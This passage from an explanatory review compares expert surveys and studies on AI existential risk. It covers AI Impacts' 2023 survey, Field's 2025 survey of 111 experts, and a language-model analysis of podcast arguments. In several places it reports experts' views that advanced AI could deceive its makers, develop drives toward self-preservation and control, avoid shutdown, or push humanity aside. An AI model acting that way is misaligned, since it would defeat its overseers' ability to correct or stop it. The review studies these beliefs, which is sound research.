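| "Future AI advances" causing the outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 points |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 points |
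| "Future AI advances" causing it "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22 points |

The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. Depending on the question, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

Nearly everyone also answered a version of Müller and Bostrom's five-outcome question, this time about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median probability given to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%, and the mean was 9%. Sixty-eight per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Overall optimism about AI evidently poorly predicts whether a researcher thinks catastrophe is a serious possibility.

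The median for extremely bad outcomes was also 5% in 2016 and 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reported a 2019 survey of authors at the same two conferences that AI Impacts used in 2022. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues give the 2019 median as 2% in the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Surveys of much the same population therefore differed by three percentage points, so it is unwise to read much into a similar gap between two professions.

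### Who gave higher estimates in 2023

Grace and colleagues published median answers for several groups of researchers. Region here means where a researcher did their undergraduate degree. The figures for outcomes other than extinction come from the five-outcome question.

| Respondents | Extinction or disempowerment | Extremely good | On balance good | On balance bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | 5% | 10% | 25% | 15% |
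| Industry | 5% | 12.75% | 30% | 15% |
| North America | 5% | 10% | 25% | 15% |
| Asia | 10% | 15% | 30% | 10% |
| Had thought little about the subject | 5% | 10% | 30% | 12% |
| Had thought a lot about it | 9% | 15% | 25% | 15% |

Researchers who worked for companies gave the same median estimate of extinction risk as others, although they were slightly more hopeful. The median was 5% among both European and North American researchers. Seniority had little effect on how likely researchers thought extremely bad outcomes were. Women tended to give less probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, so the gender gap that Pew found in experts' optimism doesn't necessarily imply a matching gap in fear.

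Region made the largest difference, and in a surprising way. Researchers who had studied in Asia gave twice the extinction estimate of the others, while also expecting better results from AI in general. If high estimates came from a dislike of technology, we would expect the more hopeful region to give the lower one. (These are medians for whole groups, so individuals within each region could still follow the expected pattern.)

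Even this difference explains very little of the variation in estimates. Suppose the mean estimates for Asia and everywhere else differ by 5 points, as the medians do, and half of the respondents studied in Asia, the split that would give region the most explanatory power. The variance between regions is then about 6 (2.5 squared), roughly 1% of the total variance of about 529 (23 squared).

People who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought little or very little. Thinking about the arguments may raise people's estimates, or worried people may think about the subject more, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. The same preprint also reports that 71% of those who had thought a lot, but only 34% of those who had thought little, gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance. That comparison can't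 be right, because the preprint also gives a median of 5% on the same question for those who had thought a lot, which is impossible if most of them answered above 10%.

Field of research may matter more than these comparisons suggest, because the six venues cover a fairly narrow range of fields. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of 327 researchers who had published at conferences on computational linguistics, the study of language by computer. Sixty-four per cent disagreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. This result may exaggerate how much more sceptical they are than the AI Impacts respondents, because "plausibly" has no agreed numerical meaning, and someone who puts the chance at 3% could either agree or disagree.

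"Industry" is also a broad category that includes many companies besides those building the most advanced models. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Their forecasts differed by employer, with academics more sceptical than staff at the leading AI companies that AI could speed up its own development explosively. But 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The sample was small and not randomly selected.

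### When AI arrives and whether it kills us

The AI Impacts surveys give good reason to treat expecting powerful AI soon and seeing a high risk of catastrophe as separate attitudes, though news reports often treat them as one.

Researchers' region has predicted their forecasts of when AI will surpass people more strongly than their judgements of its risk. In 2016 researchers who had studied in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task in about 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in about 74. Grace and colleagues found a significant difference between the two regions again in 2022 and 2023. In 2023 the Asian forecast was 11 years earlier than that of all other regions combined. The gap may have shrunk less than these figures suggest, because the 2016 comparison was with North America alone.

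The change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is more informative. ChatGPT came out between them, and respondents as a group moved their forecast of when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at everything from 2060 to 2047. The median probability given to extinction or disempowerment from AI advances stayed at 5%, and the mean went from 15.7% to 16.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the five-outcome question, the mean probability of extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%. If earlier dates made people more afraid, these risk estimates should have risen.

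This is evidence against the simple theory that expecting AI sooner means fearing it more. Forecasts could still explain risk estimates, because the forecast that matters most may be whether people can control a very capable machine, whenever it comes. Comparing averages also can't show whether the *individuals* who expect AI soonest are the most worried. AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers, so anyone can calculate this correlation.

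### How wording moves the answers

The median probability was 10% for the question about extinction caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI, and 5% for the question about extinction caused by AI advances in general. These answers are inconsistent, because the first kind of extinction is included in the second and so can't be more probable. The mean was also 3 points higher for the question that mentioned loss of control, a difference that chance would rarely produce in samples of this size. The same thing had happened in 2022.

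Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy, in which a detailed story can seem more likely than a vaguer one that includes it. No respondent made the error here, since each saw only one of the questions. But mentioning a cause moved the median by as much as having been educated in Asia did.

The five-outcome question produced a mean of 9% instead of 16%, even though it told respondents to assume that machines would surpass people at everything, and its worst outcome included disasters other than extinction. Both features should raise the answer, if they have any effect. Perhaps the mean was lower because people who must divide 100% among five outcomes tend to assign something to each.

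Wording affects the forecast dates even more. Some respondents gave the year by which a machine would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, and others gave probabilities for fixed years. The first method implied a 50% chance in 17 years, and the second in 34. When the question was about automating every occupation instead of every task, the combined forecast in the 2023 survey was 2116 rather than 2047.

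A study connected with the 2022 forecasting tournament found a much larger effect. College graduates who first saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, gave estimates of AI risk nearly a million times lower. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* (October 2025), Katja Grace doubts that this would happen with AI researchers. She argues that someone who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5.

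Differences in question wording make it hard to compare professions across surveys. If philosophers answer a question about loss of control in one survey and engineers answer one about five possible outcomes in another, the philosophers will probably look more worried even if the two groups have identical opinions. Within a single survey, everyone gets the same wording, so it is less likely to create a difference between groups.

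### Researchers who did not reply

Eighty-five per cent of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part, and they may have had different opinions from those who did. The same concern arose with Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey, which the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, refused to answer. He wrote, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 other non-respondents and obtained three more responses. These did not suggest that non-respondents expected AI later, but three responses are too few to settle the question.

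Self-selection can have a huge effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed attendees of a Harvard event on AI existential risk, using a question almost identical to AI Impacts'. Their median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. They also differed from AI Impacts' respondents in other ways, and more than two years of AI progress separated the two surveys.

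AI Impacts did more than most to avoid a skewed sample. Its invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who answered anything in 2023 reached the end, so few people can have quit in annoyance at the extinction questions. A survey that O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London published in 2025 had around 4,250 respondents, about 50% more, but a larger sample doesn't correct for skew. Its response rate was 4%, according to AI Impacts, which is not a neutral judge of a competing survey.

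Grace and colleagues also looked up public information about samples of people who had and hadn't replied. Compared with researchers in general, industry researchers were 61% as likely to respond, women 66%, people with at least 1,000 citations 69%, and people in Asia 84%. Industry and academic researchers gave the same median, so the shortage of industry researchers should hardly affect the overall median. The shortage of people in Asia would, if anything, make the published estimate too low.

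A check on respondents' backgrounds can't detect whether people skipped the survey because of their opinions. AI Impacts points out that respondents who had hardly thought about the subject also gave a median of 5%, so an influx of committed worriers can't be producing the figure. This is a good answer to the concern that worried people were more likely to respond, but it doesn't address the possibility that people who think the subject is silly ignored the survey.

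The published median of 5% would hold if a small share of non-respondents had declined because of their views and would have answered 0%, but probably not if half had. AI Impacts suggests, on the basis of a tiny poll, that perhaps 10% of non-respondents declined for this reason, though it thinks even this unlikely. If all of them would have answered 0%, and the other non-respondents resemble the people who replied, then 8.5 zeros are missing for every 100 researchers contacted. The true median would be at about the 45th percentile of the published answers, which is also 5%. If half of the non-respondents were missing zeros, the true median would be at about the 13th percentile, and probably no higher than 1%.

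### Funders and framing

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections to the 2023 survey from AI researchers and others. Some researchers suspected that AI Impacts' funding had influenced the questions. The organization has received money from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has come to regard AI as a threat to humanity's existence.

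Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to answer the survey after reading its questions. He thought many of them came from a "doomer" perspective and objected in particular to being asked to assume that machines would surpass people at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, regretted answering because the questions encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

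Grace replied that it matters whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. She said she had also written at length about the arguments against expecting AI to wipe out humanity. In the FAQ she adds that AI Impacts has had no trouble finding money for such work, so it has little reason to please anyone, and that it pays much of that money to respondents to reduce bias.

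That is a reasonable defence against the charge of deliberate distortion. The more serious worry is that people who find extinction an important subject will unintentionally write questions that make it seem likely. The critics are partly right about this, since the loss-of-control wording did produce higher answers. But Dietterich's complaint about assumptions applies to the five-outcome question, which had the lower mean, and not to the three extinction questions, which don't ask anyone to assume that such machines will exist.

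Leaving out a group is a bigger problem for predicting who worries than a framing that raises everyone's answers equally, because such a framing preserves the differences between groups. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, noted that the AI Impacts survey had omitted the main conferences on AI ethics. Many critics of the AI industry publish there, including some who regard talk of extinction as a distraction, so the results provide almost no information about how their estimates would compare. Mitchell also guessed that junior people would be more eager to reply. The citation figures support this, though seniority made little difference to the answers.

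### Surveys and statements since 2023

The AI Impacts results are now mostly outdated as a guide to what researchers expect. In 2023, respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to research and write a good machine-learning paper unaided within 19 years. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that these companies believe they could be close to fully automating AI research.

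No later AI Impacts results have replaced them. In an October 2025 post on the AI Impacts blog, Grace described the results of the 2024 round as "coming soon", and that post was still the blog's newest in May 2026.

In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in November on a more recent survey, in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, AI Impacts asked respondents what speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Thirty-five per cent chose a slower pace, 38% a faster one and 27% the current one. The difference looks like a substantial move towards caution, although the questions differ and the surveys may have reached different kinds of researcher.

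Researchers can want to slow AI development without giving a high risk estimate. One might think a 1% chance of extinction is reason enough to wait, and another might want a pause because of unemployment or cyberattacks. *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development in case that becomes necessary, but it doesn't ask for an immediate slowdown.

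Its signatories include the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic, so people can build the technology for a living and still worry about it. The list doesn't show how common that worry is inside these companies, because it selects on the outcome. It includes only people who chose to sign and provides no estimates from colleagues who didn't.

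## The 2025 survey of 111 experts on AI as tool or agent

Where AI researchers work and studied explains little of their disagreement about catastrophe. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) instead examined what experts expect advanced AI to be like and how much they know about AI safety research. Field concluded that their beliefs form two outlooks, which treat AI either as a tool people can control or as an agent they can't.

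### Recruitment and questions

Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% replied. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Field added around 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and participants in ERA:AI, a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety. Field ran the survey while taking part in the fellowship, which also funded it and supplied most of the safety researchers in the sample.

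The published shares by occupation are 66.3% academics, 16.3% industry staff and 9.3% safety researchers. These percentages fit a total of 86 people, not 111, presumably because some respondents never reached the question about occupation. They imply 57 academics, 14 people in industry and eight safety researchers, although the safety researchers' average answers to the statements below fit a group of seven, not eight.

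Respondents rated their familiarity with eight technical concepts, four from machine learning and four from AI safety. They then rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), read a short passage, and rated the statements again. Field also asked when people should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

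These are the first-round answers to eight of the statements, slightly shortened, with the average rating in each occupation:

| Statement | All who agreed | Safety | Academia | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
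| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |

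The fifth statement is the survey's main point of agreement. Field reports that 78% agreed with it in the abstract, but gives 77% in the table of results and the discussion. The statement is fairly easy to accept, even for someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%. Only 17% agreed with the ninth statement, that safety work often slows progress and wastes time, and people in industry rejected it most firmly.

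### Two outlooks, but not two groups

Field calculated the correlations between answers to different questions, and drew a network linking answers whose correlation was statistically significant and at least 0.25. The first three statements in the table tended to go together, and Field called them the "AI as a controllable tool" perspective. The fourth and fifth made up the "AI as an uncontrollable agent" perspective.

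This procedure groups beliefs rather than people. Field didn't assign respondents to either outlook, so we can't say how many experts hold each. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) did group people, sorting American adults with similar patterns of answers into four classes. The largest was "Concerned Pragmatists" (42.8%) and the smallest was "AI Ambivalent" (10.6%).

Beliefs can be correlated without dividing people into camps. Taller people tend to be heavier, for example, but most people are somewhere in the middle on both. Many of Field's respondents must have been in the middle too. Given the average, the spread and the share who agreed, between about 20% and 46% must have been neutral on whether future AIs will be tools without their own goals. Since 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated and 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them, at least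 20% agreed with both statements, which belong to different outlooks. That isn't necessarily inconsistent, because a person can think the warnings are exaggerated and still want engineers to take the problem seriously.

Field's paper has p(doom) in its title but reports no p(doom) estimates from its respondents. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) nevertheless cites Field as identifying "two polarized camps", one with a low p(doom) and one with a high p(doom).

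### Preferred dates and occupation

People who believed that AI is controllable tended to want AGI sooner. Those who wanted it "soon" gave an average rating of 3.4 to the statement that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, while those who never wanted it gave 1.8. Field describes the link between the preferred date and the perceived seriousness of the risk as one of the strongest in the data. (Field calls these preferences "timelines", a word that AI researchers usually use for forecasts. Wanting AGI soon is different from expecting it soon.)

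Most safety researchers wanted people to build AGI "eventually, but not soon". They were more likely than the others to think that existing methods could produce it, and much less likely to dismiss it as too distant to worry about. This fits the theory that different forecasts lead to different risk estimates. But these answers predate the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026, and Field warns that breakthroughs can change expert opinion quickly.

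Judging from the published averages for the three occupational groups, occupation explains roughly 19% of the variance in whether respondents think catastrophic risks are overstated, much more than it did in the AI Impacts survey. But nearly all of this comes from the seven safety researchers, and without them the difference between academia and industry explains only about 1%. Most of the seven came from a fellowship for people who had chosen to work on AI safety, so Field came close to selecting them for the opinion being measured.

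### What the experts had heard of

One of the four safety concepts was instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as avoiding shutdown, because these help achieve almost any goal. The others were the alignment problem (getting AI to pursue human values reliably), scalable oversight (supervising AIs that are more capable than people) and coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed.

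| Concept | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it | Knew it well or a fair amount |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |

In the abstract, Field reports that 21% "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but this is the share who knew it well or a fair amount. Another 16% knew a little about it, so at least 37% had heard of it. The true figure is probably higher, because the remaining 63% includes people who had heard the term but knew nothing else about it.

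Someone can also know an idea without knowing its name. 51% of respondents expected drives for self-preservation and control to emerge, so at least 14% accepted something close to the conclusion of instrumental convergence but had at most heard of the term. Similarly, 43% were unfamiliar with "empirical risk minimization", which means choosing the model that makes the smallest errors on the training data, though many of them had probably been doing it for years.

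The least familiar respondents tended to be the least concerned, but the link was weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated. With 111 respondents, the plausible range is about −0.40 to −0.05. This correlation explains only about 5% of the variance, slightly less than egalitarianism explained in the studies of environmental risk, although Field calls the general link between unfamiliarity and low concern strong.

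The difference was larger on whether we can always turn off a badly behaved AI. Of the people familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can, compared with 41% of the rest.

### Ignorance, lack of interest or community

Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk "may stem more from unfamiliarity with alignment literature than fundamental disagreement with its premises". If this is right, people who train AI models dismiss the danger partly because they don't know the arguments for it.

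Membership in the AI safety community could produce the same correlation. People who join it learn its vocabulary, and most were worried when they joined or became worried among their new colleagues. Field took the four terms from reviews of AI safety research, so knowing them is partly a sign of membership.

A rough calculation suggests that this could account for most of the correlation. Suppose the seven safety researchers average 3.5 on Field's 0-to-4 familiarity scale and the other respondents average about 1.1, which is plausible given the published percentages. Even if familiarity had no relation to concern among those other respondents, the safety researchers' answers are different enough to produce a correlation between −0.15 and −0.2 across the whole sample.

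The difference on the off switch is a little more robust. About 26 people were familiar with scalable oversight, and four of them agreed that we can always turn AIs off. None of the four could have been a safety researcher, because the seven safety researchers' average rating of 1.29 is too low for any of them to have agreed. If we remove all seven from the 26, four of the remaining 19 (21%) agreed, compared with 41% of the people who didn't know the concept. The gap is still sizeable, but with groups this small it is no longer statistically significant.

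Low concern may be a cause of ignorance as well as a result of it. A researcher who finds the idea of AI takeover silly has little reason to read about it. Grace and colleagues found higher estimates among researchers who had thought more about the subject, but that finding is equally ambiguous.

The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning than the others, so a sceptic could reverse Field's argument and say that fear of AI comes from not understanding how it works. Field attributes the difference to their focus on future superintelligent systems rather than on the failures of existing ones. That may well be so, but sceptics could likewise fairly say that they don't know the safety literature because they work on other problems.

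Field's reading experiment was a better test of causation because the passages were assigned at random. They were an excerpt on alignment by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook; Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which is mostly about the dangers of other technologies; a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner; and, for comparison, a *Wired* article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly after reading, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the four passages produced similar reactions.

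The lack of movement is only weak evidence against the ignorance explanation. Each passage took at most about five minutes to read, and 87 people got past this stage (an average of about 22 per passage), so Field could easily have missed a modest effect. But Field interprets the result as a sign of robust worldviews, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the sceptics mainly lack information.

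*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* better supports the ignorance explanation. After about an hour of talk, discussion and questions, nine of the 15 people who had known little about the arguments raised their estimates of the risk, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. However, the study had no comparison group, and it was co-written by the speaker, who had come to argue that AI could cause extinction. If ignorance keeps people calm, we would also expect people who knew more about the arguments to have given higher estimates before the event. Their estimates weren't significantly higher than those of people who knew less, although everyone there had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

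Some sceptics certainly know the arguments, and the 2023 adversarial collaboration found that sceptics could study them at length and remain sceptical. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (2026) reconstructs three of the sceptics' own arguments, including one about "checkpoints" at which people could intervene before a catastrophe. Someone convinced by this argument may know exactly what instrumental convergence is and still agree that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI.

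### Predicting concern or restating it

The tool outlook includes the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, and the agent outlook includes the belief that researchers should be concerned about them. People with the tool outlook are therefore less concerned partly by definition. To test whether an outlook predicts concern, we would have to define it without those two beliefs and then compare it with a separate risk estimate.

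The statement about turning AIs off has a milder version of the same problem. Anyone who is sure that people can always stop a dangerous AI has already rejected most scenarios in which AI kills everyone.

The two remaining statements are about whether AIs will be tools without goals and whether drives for self-preservation and control will emerge. Neither determines how dangerous AI is. A terrorist could use an obedient tool to cause a catastrophe, while an AI with its own drives might be friendly, or too weak to do much harm. Field found that people who expected AIs to be tools also tended to think the risks were overstated. This correlation is informative because people could consistently hold one belief without the other.

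The safety researchers' average was only 0.36 points above the academics' on emerging drives, but the two groups were 1.64 points apart on whether we can always turn AIs off. So the safety researchers may differ from academics more in doubting that people could overcome an AI's resistance to control than in expecting AI to resist. With seven safety researchers, this is a clue at best, though a more specific one than the contrast between "tool" and "agent".

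### Attitudes to technology in general

Field didn't ask what respondents thought of nuclear power, genetic engineering or technology in general, so the survey can't show whether techno-optimists give lower estimates of AI risk. The question about when to build AGI comes closest, but even someone who loves technology would answer "never" if they expected AGI to kill everyone.

Robin Hanson suspects that fear of AI is partly prejudice against artificial minds. The answers about AI welfare have some bearing on this, because people with that prejudice would presumably be reluctant to care about the welfare of such minds. The safety researchers were the most worried about AI, but they were also the most willing to accept that its welfare might matter, with an average rating a full point above the academics'. Across all respondents, the belief that AI welfare might matter had little correlation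 with the other beliefs.

Answers to Field's open-ended questions show that respondents who made sceptical remarks could have opposite attitudes to the industry. One thought the most pressing current risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", rather than evil AI destroying humanity. Another, asked what was most implausible or problematic about the reading, complained that the United States was copying Europe's "incredibly stupid" restrictions on AI development. Field published only a selection of these answers, so we don't know how common either attitude was.

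The public's concern about AI may partly reflect a general tendency to worry. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* found that the Americans least concerned about AI also rated problems in their communities, such as dangerous driving, as least severe. The paper attributes this to underlying worldviews, as the cultural theory of risk would. But some people choose higher numbers on any questionnaire about problems, which would produce the same pattern.

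## The arguments experts give in long interviews

Field asked experts to rate ready-made statements. In a long interview, experts choose their own arguments, so a listener can follow how they reason from their beliefs about AI to a conclusion about its danger. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) traces this reasoning in hundreds of episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, whose guests typically talk for two or three hours. The paper was posted in December 2025, and a heavy revision in September 2026 changed some of the results.

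The main finding is that optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagree mostly about what AI will do and why, and much less about what is good or bad. Face-to-face debates between the two sides in 2023 suggested the same. This seems to support the theory that different forecasts produce different risk estimates, but the arguments guests give in interviews may not be the ones that convinced them.

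### From a transcript to a root disagreement

Language models did nearly all of the work. In most steps, a DeepSeek model and a Claude model worked separately, then a third model compared their answers and produced a final version.

1. The models summarised what each guest said about AI's risks and effects.
2. From the summaries they extracted each conclusion and the premises supporting it. Where an argument had a gap, they added the unspoken premise that would make it coherent.
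3. They sorted the premises into facts, forecasts, definitions, causal claims and values.
4. They labelled each conclusion by topic and as optimistic, pessimistic or neutral.
5. They paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones on the same topic and judged whether the two really contradicted each other.
6. Where they did, the models listed the conflicting premises and picked out the "roots", which are conflicts that don't depend on any earlier conflict.

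This produced 1,943 conclusions, of which 209 were about existential risk. Of those, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The models compared 9,182 opposing pairs on existential risk and classified 82% as real contradictions. In the rest, the guests were talking about different things or could both have been right.

An expert can reach an optimistic conclusion without estimating that the risk is low. One optimistic argument is that extinction by AI would be less bad than extinction by disease, because the AI would carry on doing something interesting. A pessimistic argument, close to Emily Bender's view, is that talk of a superintelligent uprising distracts people from the harm AI already does.

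Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments. Neither found any invented content, and both accepted 196 without reservation. People did not check the later steps, which rely on agreement between two models. On existential risk, the models identified the same conflict 74% of the time, and when they did, they agreed on its type 85% of the time. This is fairly consistent, but both models could be making the same mistakes.

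### LeCun and Yampolskiy

The first version of the paper compares the arguments of Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun concluded that it is implausible that an uncontrollable superintelligence will suddenly appear and wipe out humanity. The models found 12 premises behind this conclusion. LeCun expected progress to be gradual, which would leave time to develop safeguards, and saw no reason why intelligence should bring a desire to dominate. He argued that AI could become safe the way jet engines did, through decades of small improvements.

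Yampolskiy's argument had 31 premises. He argued that modern AI comes from a training process its makers poorly understand, that no test can rule out that a system is deceiving them, and that a single failure could be fatal for humanity.

LeCun's and Yampolskiy's arguments conflict in several places, but the models traced these conflicts to one disagreement. LeCun held that "AI behavior can be controlled through design", while Yampolskiy held that controlling a superintelligence is "fundamentally impossible". If Yampolskiy is right, gradual progress delays the problem without solving it.

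At root, the two men disagree about what would happen if people tried to control machines that nobody has built. The models classified this disagreement as factual because both men simply asserted their positions. The types are based on how speakers state their claims, so a "factual" disagreement may be no easier to settle than one about a forecast.

Yampolskiy's argument also contained five unstated value premises, which the models supplied. Two of them are that it is bad for humanity to be destroyed and for people to suffer extremely. LeCun would presumably agree with most of the five.

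In the revised paper, the models traced the disagreement between Marc Andreessen, a technology investor, and Eliezer Yudkowsky to whether arguments for existential risk make any testable claim and whether they contradict themselves. Their different forecasts followed from these disagreements. New facts about AI would not easily settle a dispute over what counts as a scientific claim.

### What divides optimists from pessimists

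A type of premise that is common in the arguments will also turn up often among the disagreements, just by chance. Truong and colleagues therefore compared each type's share of the roots with its share of all premises in the same pairs. In the LeCun and Yampolskiy pair, for instance, 20 of the 43 premises were factual, so a conflict placed at random would be factual 47% of the time. These are the averages over all contradictory pairs, with the results for AI and human relationships alongside:

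| Type | Existential risk: roots | Existential risk: premises | Relationships: roots | Relationships: premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 40% | 29% | 42% | 24% |
| Forecasts | 26% | 11% | 11% | 12% |
| Facts | 19% | 39% | 7% | 34% |
| Values | 11% | 17% | 30% | 26% |
| Definitions | 4% | 5% | 10% | 4% |

On existential risk, causal claims and forecasts make up about two thirds of the roots but only two fifths of the premises. The nearly 7,500 contradictory pairs came from only 193 conclusions, each used many times. Allowing for this, Truong and colleagues estimate that causal claims' share of the roots exceeds their share of the premises by 6 to 17 percentage points, and that forecasts' share does so by 11 to 19. These ranges are probably still too narrow, because they were calculated as if conclusions by the same guest were independent.

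The first version is a useful check because it used a similar procedure on much the same interviews. Causal claims, forecasts and facts made up almost the same shares of the roots as in the revision (37%, 27% and 19%), but definitions made up 17% and values only 1%. The low rank of values is therefore fairly secure, though their exact share depends heavily on the procedure.

The share of causal claims may also be too high. Truong and colleagues mention that in *Decoding cultural conflicts* (2023), language models identified the sources of conflict in short written scenarios almost as well as people did, but too often attributed the conflict to differing causal beliefs.

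The revised paper groups the arguments about existential risk under five questions. The most common argument on each side, with the number of speakers who made it, was:

| Question | Optimists | Pessimists |
|---|---|---|
| How quickly could AI become powerful enough to matter? | No visible route leads to superintelligence soon (10) | Technology is outgrowing people's ability to handle it (10) |
| Can people engineer AI's motives and keep control? | AI didn't evolve, so it has no drive to dominate (5) | An AI with other goals would push humanity aside (12) |
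| Does the danger come from people or from AI itself? | People misusing AI are the danger (8) | A few states or companies will use AI to control everyone else (7) |
| Will AI protect humanity or replace it? | AI will help defeat threats such as engineered diseases (5) | AI will make humans obsolete (6) |
| Is it too early for precautions? | Other threats are more credible and should come first (5) | Complacency and denial are delaying safety work (6) |

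On the third question the two sides partly agree, since both fear what people will do with AI. The first version found the same difference across the causal disputes. One side regards AI as something people design, and the other as something that emerges from a process nobody fully foresees. Field used a completely different method and found a similar contrast, between a controllable tool and an uncontrollable agent.

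### Profession, gender and attitude

Truong and colleagues also tested whether a guest's background predicted optimism or pessimism. This analysis covered every AI topic, from deepfakes to education, so it says little about existential risk in particular. A conclusion could belong to up to three topics, which gave 3,215 cases. Their regression coefficients imply these shares at an average point in the podcast's run:

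| Speaker | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male academic | 29% | 51% | 20% |
| Female academic | 34% | 39% | 27% |
| Male industry leader | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| Man in a technical job in industry | 39% | 35% | 26% |
| Man from the arts or media | 25% | 65% | 10% |

Industry leaders were significantly more optimistic than academics, and people from the arts and media were the most pessimistic. In the AI Impacts survey, by contrast, industry and academic researchers gave the same median estimate of extinction risk. Some of the podcast's industry leaders have a company to promote, unlike most researchers employed in industry.

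Even so, profession is a weak predictor. In a group with equal numbers of male academics and male industry leaders, it would explain only about 2.5% of the variance in whether a conclusion is pessimistic.

Women were less pessimistic than men in the same profession, and the gap was slightly larger after controlling for topic. Pew found the opposite among AI experts: women were much less likely than men to expect AI to have a good effect on the country. Only about 12% of the guests in the first version were women, so the podcast result may depend on which few women Fridman invited.

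Pessimistic conclusions became more common after the release of ChatGPT, with the odds about 47% higher than before. Most of the guests in the two periods were different people, so this doesn't mean anyone changed their mind.

Pessimistic conclusions rested on about half a premise more than neutral ones, while optimistic conclusions showed no clear difference. The mix of types was nearly identical. No type's share differed by more than two percentage points between optimistic or pessimistic conclusions and neutral ones. If pessimism about AI were openly a matter of moral alarm, pessimists should have used more value premises, and they didn't. (The first version had reported several differences in the mix, including fewer value premises among pessimists. They disappeared in the revision.)

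These findings come from the guests of one podcast, some of whom are experts only in a loose sense. The existential risk comparisons include the film director Alex Garland and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson. Guests who come to talk about AI are often famous for a strong opinion on it, so the sample is partly selected on the outcome. This may explain why only 8% of the conclusions about existential risk were neutral, compared with 20% across all topics. People with no firm view are probably much more common among ordinary researchers, whose reasons may also differ.

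### Disagreements about AI companions

Values and definitions matter more when guests discuss AI and human relationships. Eugenia Kuyda, founder of the chatbot company Replika, argued that AI companions can relieve loneliness, and said that 80% of conversations with Replika's chatbot make users feel better immediately. In a separate interview, the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman was troubled by AI personas on dating sites because he thinks real human contact is preferable. Someone could accept Kuyda's figure and still agree with Huberman. The models found three conflicts between Kuyda and Huberman, all about values.

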